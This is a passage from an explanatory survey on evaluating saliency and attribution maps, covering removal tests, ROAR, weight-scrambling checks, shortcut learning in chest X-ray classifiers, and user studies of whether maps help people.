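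There may also be no ranking that is best at every step. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) point out in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that such a ranking exists only if the best set of features of each size contains the best set one feature smaller. Suppose patch A alone scores 0.5, B and C each score 0.1 alone, A with either of them scores 0.6, and B and C together score 0.9. The best single patch is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can be best at both steps.

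The two tests also suit different maps. The deletion test begins with images close to the original, while the insertion test begins with images far from it. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more supporting detail early on, and sharper maps do better on deletion. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion while its own method leads on deletion.

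### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text

The same idea works for text. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing models, and have simple formulas:

comprehensiveness = *F*(whole text) − *F*(text without those words)

sufficiency = *F*(whole text) − *F*(those words alone)

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. Suppose a network gives the review "The plot is dull and the acting wooden" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and an explanation picks out "dull" and "wooden". If the probability falls to 0.90 when only those two words are kept, the sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. If it falls to 0.55 when those two words are removed, the comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.40.

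But the remaining words are "The plot is and the acting", which nobody would write. We can't tell from the score whether the probability fell because the damning words were missing or because the sentence no longer made sense.

### When the altered input is unlike anything in training

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem can be for images. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent.

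So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on images with blanked pixels. A deletion curve may therefore be steep partly because of the blanking itself, whichever pixels the map ranked first.

The choice of fill also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the insertion test restores an oval region on a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon. Blurring the background reduces this risk, and they note that it also raised every method's insertion score. For deletion they used a plain fill, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but other researchers could reasonably choose different fills and get different scores.

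Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, compared five ways of replacing part of an image, using a network that finds water in satellite radar images of floods. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed outside the patch. The replacements were the lowest pixel value, the average value for land, a value sampled from the patch's surroundings, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in a random order.

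Water usually looks dark on radar, so filling a patch of land with the lowest value made it resemble water, and the resulting maps mostly marked land as important. Shuffling the pixels instead produced maps that marked the shoreline. When the fill was the average land value, water supported the prediction in some scenes and counted against it in others. Patch size also mattered, because a large square can cover a narrow river and both its banks, which then all get a single score.

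Schlegel and Hänsch had the same difficulty when they used a deletion test to find the most faithful maps. They first tried filling the deleted regions with random noise, but the network labelled noisy regions as water whatever had been there. So they replaced water with the average value for land, and land with the average value for water. Maps that ranked water first did best. But replacing water with typical land values is very likely to remove predicted water, so the choice of fill may have helped those maps.

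The shuffled-pixel maps also scored well in scenes with small, scattered areas of water. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that this is a coincidence, because shuffling a patch that contains a thin river mixes water with land. The map then marks the river as important, but the network may have been responding to the broken shoreline. The deletion test doesn't distinguish a map that is right by coincidence from one that is right for a better reason.

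Changing the fill doesn't always change which method scores highest. Møller and colleagues tested three methods on one image classifier with noise, black and blurred fills, and got the same ranking each time, though the top method's lead over the second was 0.199 with black and 0.063 with blur. In the *AttributionLab* simulation, an unfamiliar fill alone spoiled the insertion test's ranking.

### Removing pixels and retraining

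Hooker and colleagues responded by retraining the network after removing the pixels, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution map for every training and test image and replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. They trained new networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further. They tested 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each altered collection.

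The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. Two variants did far better than random. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of an image, then one averages the squares of the results and the other takes their variance.

The way the pixels were ranked probably caused part of the poor result. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking the pixels, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring moves pixels with large negative attributions from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and these pixels can carry as much information as those with large positive attributions.

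Random pixels are also an odd standard of comparison, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blanked half the pixels in a collection of bird photographs and retrained a network. Its accuracy was 71 per cent when the blanked pixels were scattered at random, and 28 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle. The rectangle would easily pass the test that the gradient failed, even though it was chosen without any information about the network.

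This may explain much of the original result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best-performing variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues also blurred the maps from several methods before running the test, and the blurred maps got better scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes later versions of ROAR that address problems with filling every removed pixel with the same value. In one of these versions, ROAD, blurring helped in 78 of 81 comparisons.

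Blurring a map doesn't use the network, so it can't add information about it. Song and colleagues correctly conclude that a better ROAR score alone isn't evidence of a more informative map. But the blurred maps aren't necessarily less accurate. If a map had every sign wrong, reversing the signs would correct it without adding information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence that ROAR favours large connected regions.

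A more basic objection is that the retrained network isn't the one the attributions describe. Song and colleagues prove this matters with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, where the label equals *x*₁ and *x*₂ is random. In network terms, suppose one network relies on *x*₁ and a bad one relies on *x*₂. Correct attributions would lead ROAR to remove *x*₁ for the first network and *x*₂ for the second, but a network retrained without *x*₂ could still get the label from *x*₁. If the attributions always pointed to *x*₁, ROAR would remove it both times, leaving no information about the label. Those attributions would get a better ROAR score despite being wrong about the second network. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly observes that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

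The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining has the same problem. Each example has 16 features. All 16 contain a shared disturbance, and four also contain a signal that determines the label. To create the worst possible ranking, they ranked the other 12 features first, then removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the four features with the signal. They took this as evidence that ROAR had correctly exposed a bad ranking.

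But the 12 features are suppressor variables. A linear model fitted to this data will generally use them to cancel the disturbance in the other four, so removing them should make that model less accurate. The test without retraining was therefore right about the original model. The retrained model didn't need the 12 features because it could cancel the disturbance using the other four alone. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features weren't needed to predict the label, but this doesn't establish whether the original model used them.

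Retraining doesn't solve redundancy either. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, accuracy for some methods didn't drop until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

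They also note that Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which have strong theoretical foundations, generally score relatively low on removal tests. This isn't necessarily a fault, because these methods aim to divide credit among inputs, and the best division may not give the best order in which to remove pixels.

### Scores that rise because more text remains

For language models, some researchers use soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are meant to disturb the input less. The soft sufficiency test uses each word's attribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping that word. It sets the numbers that represent the other words to zero and compares the model's output with its output for the full text. The soft comprehensiveness test instead uses each word's attribution as the probability of removing it.

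Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can get a high soft score just by giving large attributions. Larger attributions keep more of the text, which usually keeps the output closer to the original. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for sufficiency, better than Integrated Gradients, which kept 18 words and scored 0.089.

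Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the words. They raise each attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target share π. Suppose four words have attributions of 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The test then keeps about one of the four on average. With α = ½, the attributions become 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which leaves their order unchanged but makes the test keep 40 per cent of the words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5 to 95 per cent and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

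With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models, Llama and Mistral. Random attributions still beat two or three of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness, and most methods did better than them only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the models need a lot of context to do the task or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

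Huang and Chan's new method had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, three other methods would have had a higher average without a single collection of yes-or-no questions, on which the new method scored 2.40. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than blanking the whole text. Such scores suggest that unfamiliar inputs are still a problem for the soft tests, and Huang and Chan accept that the texts they altered may differ from natural ones.

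### Methods that optimise the test

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce rankings that do well on the removal test, while keeping the network being explained fixed. For each training image, the second network ranks the pixels. They keep the top *k* pixels, with *k* chosen at random, and replace the rest with black, blur or noise. They then adjust the second network's weights to raise the probability that the fixed network assigns to its original answer. After training on 10,000 images, the second network can rank the pixels of a new image in about 0.004 seconds, compared with about 13 seconds for RISE.

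Møller and colleagues scored this method, Ra-NEM, by insertion minus deletion on four image classifiers. It had the highest average, 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three classifiers but fifth on an older one, VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. They suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes loses mainly because it has to predict a good ranking for each new image without trying out any removals on it.

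In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) discuss another method that optimises the measure used to judge it. They argue that such a method should be expected to win, so using that measure biases the comparison. Møller and colleagues argue that optimising the curves directly makes sense if people want faithfulness as these curves define it.

If someone wants to know which few pixels are enough to preserve the output, it seems right to use a method that searches for them. But the search will also favour pixels that score well because of flaws in the test. For one image, Ra-NEM highlighted the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the network didn't need most of the head. Alternatively, a sharp outline on a plain or blurred background may make a good drawing of a hammer, which the network might recognise even if its output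 for the original photograph depended on the metal surface.

Some evidence suggests that the rankings aren't specific to one fill. For one classifier, Møller and colleagues trained versions of Ra-NEM with only blur, only noise or only black, and tested them all with the usual blur for insertion and black for deletion. These versions scored from 0.450 to 0.465, compared with 0.468 for training with all three fills. The version trained only with noise did almost as well as the best, although the test used no noise.

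Ra-NEM also needed to blacken fewer pixels than RISE to change a network's answer (17 per cent against 24 per cent on one classifier), but this is another removal test. Running Ra-NEM on networks that must use a planted feature, or on networks with hand-set weights, would be a more independent check.

### Training the model on missing inputs

If the problem is that a network was never trained on partly blank inputs, we can train it on them from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring hidden words. During training, a special marker replaces a varying share of the words, so the model learns to handle positions that carry no information. Madsen and colleagues say this makes removal baselines "in-distribution by construction", meaning that they are the kind of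 input the model was trained on.

This is a good reply to the objection about unfamiliar inputs. If hiding a word changes the output, the cause is much more likely to be the missing word than the strangeness of the text. Unlike ROAR, the test also uses the same model that the attributions describe.

Training with hidden inputs can't be used to test existing networks that were trained without them, and it can change what a model depends on. A network that uses only one of two thermometer readings will do badly whenever that reading is hidden, so this training would push it to use both. Even then, hiding either reading might have little effect on the output.

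### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues kept the input fixed, unlike in a removal test, and randomised the network's weights layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. In another version, they randomised only one layer. Each time, they compared the new attribution map with the original by eye and with several similarity measures.

They also trained a network on shuffled labels until its answers matched those labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared the maps for this network with the maps for a network trained on the true labels, using test images. If a method reflects what a network has learned about the relation between images and labels, the maps should differ.

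The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation failed because its map kept the same outline of the bird. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. A person could still make out the bird in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But when the ranking included the signs of the attributions, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a randomised network for one from a trained network.

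The outline that remains after the weights are scrambled may be correct. If the image is a white digit on a black background and the baseline is black, Integrated Gradients gives the background pixels zero whatever the weights, so a correct map of the scrambled network would also show the digit's shape. This doesn't explain the result for Guided Backpropagation, whose attributions hardly changed even within the object.

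*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test also depend on the images and the task. When an image contains one object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and a random network may look alike because there is only one thing to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. Each trained network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to identify, while a random network's maps looked different. Guided Backpropagation and the gradient both passed this version of the test.

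These findings are compatible. Guided Backpropagation's output may depend on which of two objects a trained network uses, yet show much the same outline for a trained and a random network when there is only one object. If so, the method could help locate the relevant object, but the details within the outline would not show which parts of the object the network uses.

Despite the criticism, the weight test is still a routine check on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The test can't show this, because a method would also pass if it returned a correct map with every sign reversed, or if it used the weights to generate random numbers.

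Møller and colleagues also ran a version of the test on nine methods. The average correlation between original and scrambled maps ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, where zero means the maps are unrelated, so the test did little to separate the methods. Ra-NEM's correlation was 0.051, which they count as a pass. But Ra-NEM's second network uses the internal signals of the network it explains, and scrambling the weights would disrupt those signals whether or not the original maps were right.

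Passing a weight-scrambling test shows that the attributions depend on the weights, but not that they are correct. A clear failure is more informative, because an attribution map that stays the same while the network's output changes completely can't reliably show what that output depends on.

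## Comparisons with what people see and understand

Many researchers judge attribution maps against people rather than against the network, by checking whether a map highlights what an expert would point to or helps someone work with the network. Comparing a map with an expert's judgment makes sense only if the network relies on the features the expert uses, and several experiments show that networks can rely on quite different ones.

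### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations can work by changing patterns that help predict the label.

They treat a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the feature is useful if

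average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of the lowest *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify inputs, but an opponent can make it misleading with small changes to the input. Suppose 1,000 pixels are each brighter by 0.01 in one class and darker by 0.01 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum of these pixels differs by 20 between the classes, which a network can easily use. But an opponent can reverse the pattern by changing each pixel by 0.02, which is too little for people to notice.

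To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each training image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the image as a cat, then gave it that label. To a person, thousands of images in the new training set would look mislabelled. The researchers then trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

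In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so every image of a dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like would label every ordinary image of a dog "cat". The table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that the networks classified correctly.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
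| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%. The altered images might still contain faint traces of visible features that match the random labels, but this can't explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. The networks must have learned patterns that people don't see. The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns when visible features are also available.

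Later work disputes what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as natural features, from which a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, and such bugs wouldn't explain how new networks learned to classify ordinary photographs.

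An attribution map can highlight the right place and still mislead. If a map shades a cat's face, a reader will probably assume the network responded to the eyes and whiskers, but the network may have responded to a faint texture in the same pixels.

### Five per cent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) hid most of each CIFAR-10 image and left the colours of the remaining pixels unchanged. They masked one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. They stopped when 5 per cent of the pixels were left, or about 51 of 1,024.

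Three networks trained on whole images classified 92 to 95 per cent of images correctly from a selected 5 per cent of their pixels, almost the same as from the whole images. From a random 5 per cent, they did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the selected pixel subsets averaged 19.2 per cent, compared with roughly 94 per cent for people who see whole images. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

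ImageNet photographs gave similar results. On average, a standard network needed only 9 per cent of an image's pixels to stay at least 90 per cent confident, and those pixels were often near the border. In a picture of a pizza, they mostly traced the plate and the table behind it.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remnants alone. These networks reached 92 to 95 per cent accuracy on other remnants, which the researchers took as proof that the pixels carry real statistical signals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trained network had guided the choice of pixels, and their positions alone can reveal the class. If the procedure tended to keep pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could tell them apart without using the colours. Carter and colleagues also gave one network's remnants to a second network of the same design, trained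 on whole images, and it classified only 25.8 per cent correctly.

A network can be confident about an image even after so many pixels have been removed that people can't recognize what is left. A method that correctly reported which pixels were enough for the network's output would then produce a map that looks like nonsense to people. The remaining pixels don't show what the output depended on when the whole image was present, since many different sets of pixels may be enough to produce it.

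### Signs of where an X-ray was taken

DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 networks that used features people can see but a radiologist would ignore. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that taking the positive and negative training images from different sources "allows an AI system to just learn to recognize datasets".

Collecting images from more similar places didn't solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on a second dataset whose positive and negative images both came from one region of Spain, and these networks also did much worse on outside images. Simpler networks had the same problem. The problem also remained when networks were tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so it is less likely that the poor results came from including patients whose lungs looked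 healthy.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a program to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the lungs, but it also often added or removed the side markers and altered the edges of the image. Testing at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut, because some also work there. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at either hospital, and sex may be associated with infection at both. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

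*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later looked for such clues directly in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found no clinically viable imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

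The problem also affects networks that detect collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray shows that someone has already made the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that networks performed worse when the test left out images with drains.

### Radiologists' outlines as an answer key

Researchers often evaluate attribution maps by comparing them with human annotations. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. Other scores measure how much of the map overlaps the annotated region.

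Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied the pointing game to 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. When radiologists who hadn't drawn the outlines marked the most representative point of each finding, 88.8 per cent of their points fell inside.

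The convolutional network's rate varied greatly with the disease. It was 96.4 per cent for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training images, and 5.3 per cent for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. Size probably explains part of the difference. A map that always highlighted the middle of the chest would hit many enlarged hearts without using the network.

A low score may mean that the map is wrong or that the network relies on a part of the image that the radiologist doesn't. In the tumour and timestamp example, there are four possibilities, because the network may rely on either one and the map may highlight either one.

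| Network relies on | Map highlights | Agreement with the radiologist | Is the map right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Tumour | High | Yes |
| Tumour | Timestamp | Low | No |
| Timestamp | Timestamp | Low | Yes |
| Timestamp | Tumour | High | No |

The score depends only on what the map highlights, so a right map and a wrong one that highlight the same thing get the same score. It would give a high score to the map in the last row, which doesn't show the doctor the shortcut, and a low score to the one in the third row, which does.

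Even a good network may use features that an expert wouldn't mark, such as suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues give the example of the weather in a photograph. An expert who saw the weather highlighted in the attribution map might wrongly reject the network.

Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence other than the score. Chapagai and colleagues provide some for the transformer. They measured how strongly each method's maps concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM's values had correlations of at most 0.22 with those of LIME and SHAP, while LIME and SHAP had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62 with each other. This suggests that the low hit rate came at least partly from Grad-CAM, although two methods can agree and both be wrong.

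### A sensible map beside a wrong answer

Hospitals might still hope that a strange-looking map would warn them of a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

concentration = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

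If 90 per cent of the attribution falls on a region that covers 60 per cent of the image, the concentration is 1.5. They then measured how well this number separated the network's correct alarms from its false ones. The scores below, for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, give the chance that a randomly chosen correct alarm ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence here is the distance between the network's score and the threshold for raising an alarm.

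| Hospital | Map concentration | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there they were less informative than the network's own confidence. Including them in a combined warning system made it perform worse in Hanoi. Highly concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors at the training hospital, so the system had learned to treat them as a sign of error, but in Hanoi they went with fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues suspect that a different mix of diseases caused much of the reversal.

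In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half would reduce this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would reduce it to 50.3 per cent.

None of this shows that the maps were unfaithful. If a network mistakes the shadow of a rib for a tumour, a correct map will highlight the shadow, which is in the chest. For this convolutional network, the values in the Grad-CAM map, before the software removes the negative ones, add up exactly to the class score apart from a constant. So a map can have an exact mathematical relation to the output and still not show that the output is wrong. The study used only one summary of each map and no human readers, so a radiologist might notice something that summary misses.

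### Whether maps help people

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. Of these, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had none. Among those 47 studies, 55 per cent had at least one condition in which maps helped, 70 per cent had at least one in which they made no difference, and 30 per cent had at least one in which they did harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies had several conditions, and they don't measure the size of the effects. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

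The benefit depended on the task. When people had to predict or judge the network's behaviour, maps usually helped only where the network was wrong. When people classified the images themselves with the network's assistance, maps usually helped only where it was right, and they can also lead people to repeat its mistakes. Müller cites a study in which medical experts saw disease in healthy images, and several in which maps made people agree with the network more often without improving their accuracy.

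Attribution maps helped people most consistently when the task was to find a bias. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a typical experiment, in which 242 people studied a network trained on biased photographs to tell huskies from wolves. They saw a few images with the network's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for new images. They could not rely on the true labels, because the network was wrong half the time. The paper also reports that people were worse at predicting a network's answers with uninformative maps than with no maps.

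According to Müller, experiments by Colin and colleagues found that attribution maps helped people predict a network's answers when they had to notice a bias or learn how the network told very similar classes apart. The maps didn't help people understand why a network often misclassified particular images. A map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, which may be enough to reveal that it used a snowy background, but not to explain why it confused two objects in the same place.

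Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave people with machine-learning experience two tasks. In one, they said which of two networks was more likely to classify a given image correctly: one that detected buses and trains, or one that had mistakenly learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. In the other, they said whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. Some people saw maps only on the 32 examples they learned from, and others also saw them on the test questions. One kind of map, the "oracle", was artificial and used simple rules to signal the right answer.

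| Maps provided | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the maps made a statistically significant difference compared with having no map, after correction for multiple comparisons. But the study was small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published margins puts the effect of the oracle on the first task, when people had it throughout, between a loss of 5 points and a gain of 21. The results are too imprecise to show that maps are useless, but they do show that a map designed to give away the answer may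 not produce an obvious improvement, since people interpreted it in very different ways.

The participants' written descriptions suggest one reason. In the blurring task, 83 per cent of people without maps mentioned that images the network had already rejected stayed rejected, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some of the latter proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles and streaks of colour.

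*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a small benefit from maps. Experts working with a model were right 81.7 per cent of the time when they had maps and a list of the concepts the model had detected, and 75 per cent of the time when they had only the list. If maps made no difference, a study with so few experts would still show a gap at least this large in their favour about 9 per cent of the time.

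### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

The bias experiments do not show whether a map can alert someone who does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed this reliance by adding the clue to images from other classes. They classed a network as faulty if the clue switched its answer to the clue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if every clue did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

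They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Only some participants knew that the network might rely on a false clue. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier, using SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the network's answers.

None of the explanations was effective for people who hadn't been warned. For people who had been, only one method was effective. It tests whether a network depends on a concept the user names in advance, and it worked only for visible clues. Müller counts what appears to be the same experiment among those that found a benefit, because people with maps were somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty network. Both readings can be right if the maps lowered people's ratings of the faulty network, but not enough to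 make them reject it.

If a hospital tag appears only on some images, even an accurate map can't highlight it on the others. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared maps from faulty and normal networks on images without the clue, and found that the methods couldn't conclusively reveal the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for unknown clues, and proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation detect them. Even if a program can tell the maps of faulty and normal networks apart, a person who has no normal network for comparison may not notice anything odd.

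Such discoveries are still possible, as with the source tag on the horse pictures. An unexpected pattern is more likely to show up in maps for many images, which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, than in a single map beside its prediction.

### Readable maps and faithful maps

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, "we cannot expect" explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They warn that methods designed to produce tidy maps hide patterns the network uses. Carter and colleagues make the same complaint about methods that favour what people expect to see.

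Smoothing an attribution map can remove a feature that the network uses. Suppose a network responds to a fine checkerboard of light and dark pixels, and a correct map gives the pixels alternating attributions of 1 and −1. Averaging each attribution with its neighbours brings the whole area close to zero, so the smoother map no longer shows the checkerboard.

Smoothing can make an attribution map more accurate if the speckles come from sampling error. Adding up the attributions in each patch makes a map easier to read and keeps their total, so it may suit a doctor who wants to know about regions rather than pixels. The lost detail matters when the reader assumes the simpler map is complete.

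The conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues also seems too strong if an explanation is meaningful whenever people can learn something useful from it. An engineer can learn that something is wrong from a map that correctly marks a patch of sky in a picture of a traffic light, even if nobody can say what the network responds to in that patch.

Another option is to change the network so that a faithful map of it is easier to read. Ilyas and colleagues prove for a simple model that training against adversarial examples can bring the gradient closer to the direction that separates the classes. This may reduce accuracy, because the network loses some useful features. It is also only a partial remedy, since Carter and colleagues found that a network trained this way still gave confident answers from a few meaningless pixels.

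*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines such training with smoothing inside the network. In its user study, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from an ordinary network and two modified ones on whether each map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings measure plausibility. To test whether the students understood the network, researchers would have to ask them to predict what it does next.

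Plausibility is a reasonable aim when people want the map for its own sake. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the part of a painting that showed, for example, the Virgin Mary, then ranked seven maps of the same painting. The stated purpose was to test how well the maps matched human perception, and asking people is the right way to do that. Plausibility can also help in choosing between two equally faithful maps, since the more readable one will be more useful.

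Similarly, designers can train a tool on radiologists' outlines of tumours to direct attention to possible tumours, and judge it by whether radiologists find more with it, without claiming anything about how the network reached its answer. But people tend to assume that a network is correct when its map highlights something relevant, so the map's caption matters. A hospital could honestly caption such a map "where to look", but it would need evidence about the network to caption it "why the network suspects cancer".

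## Language models: self-reports and internal measurements

Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can answer questions about what its output depended on. If a user suggests an answer to a trivia question and the model gives that answer, the user can ask whether it would have answered differently without the suggestion. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also trace its calculation from the prompt to the answer and change parts of it. But the model's reply may be false, and researchers may misinterpret an internal measurement, so they have to check both by experiment.

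### Attention weights as attributions

Attention weights look like ready-made attributions. A transformer uses them at each layer to combine information from different words:

α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is the information from word *i*, and the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1.

In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that people shouldn't read attention weights as explanations. In the text classifiers they studied, the weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effects of removing words, and very different weights could produce almost the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network needs one procedure that works for every text. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

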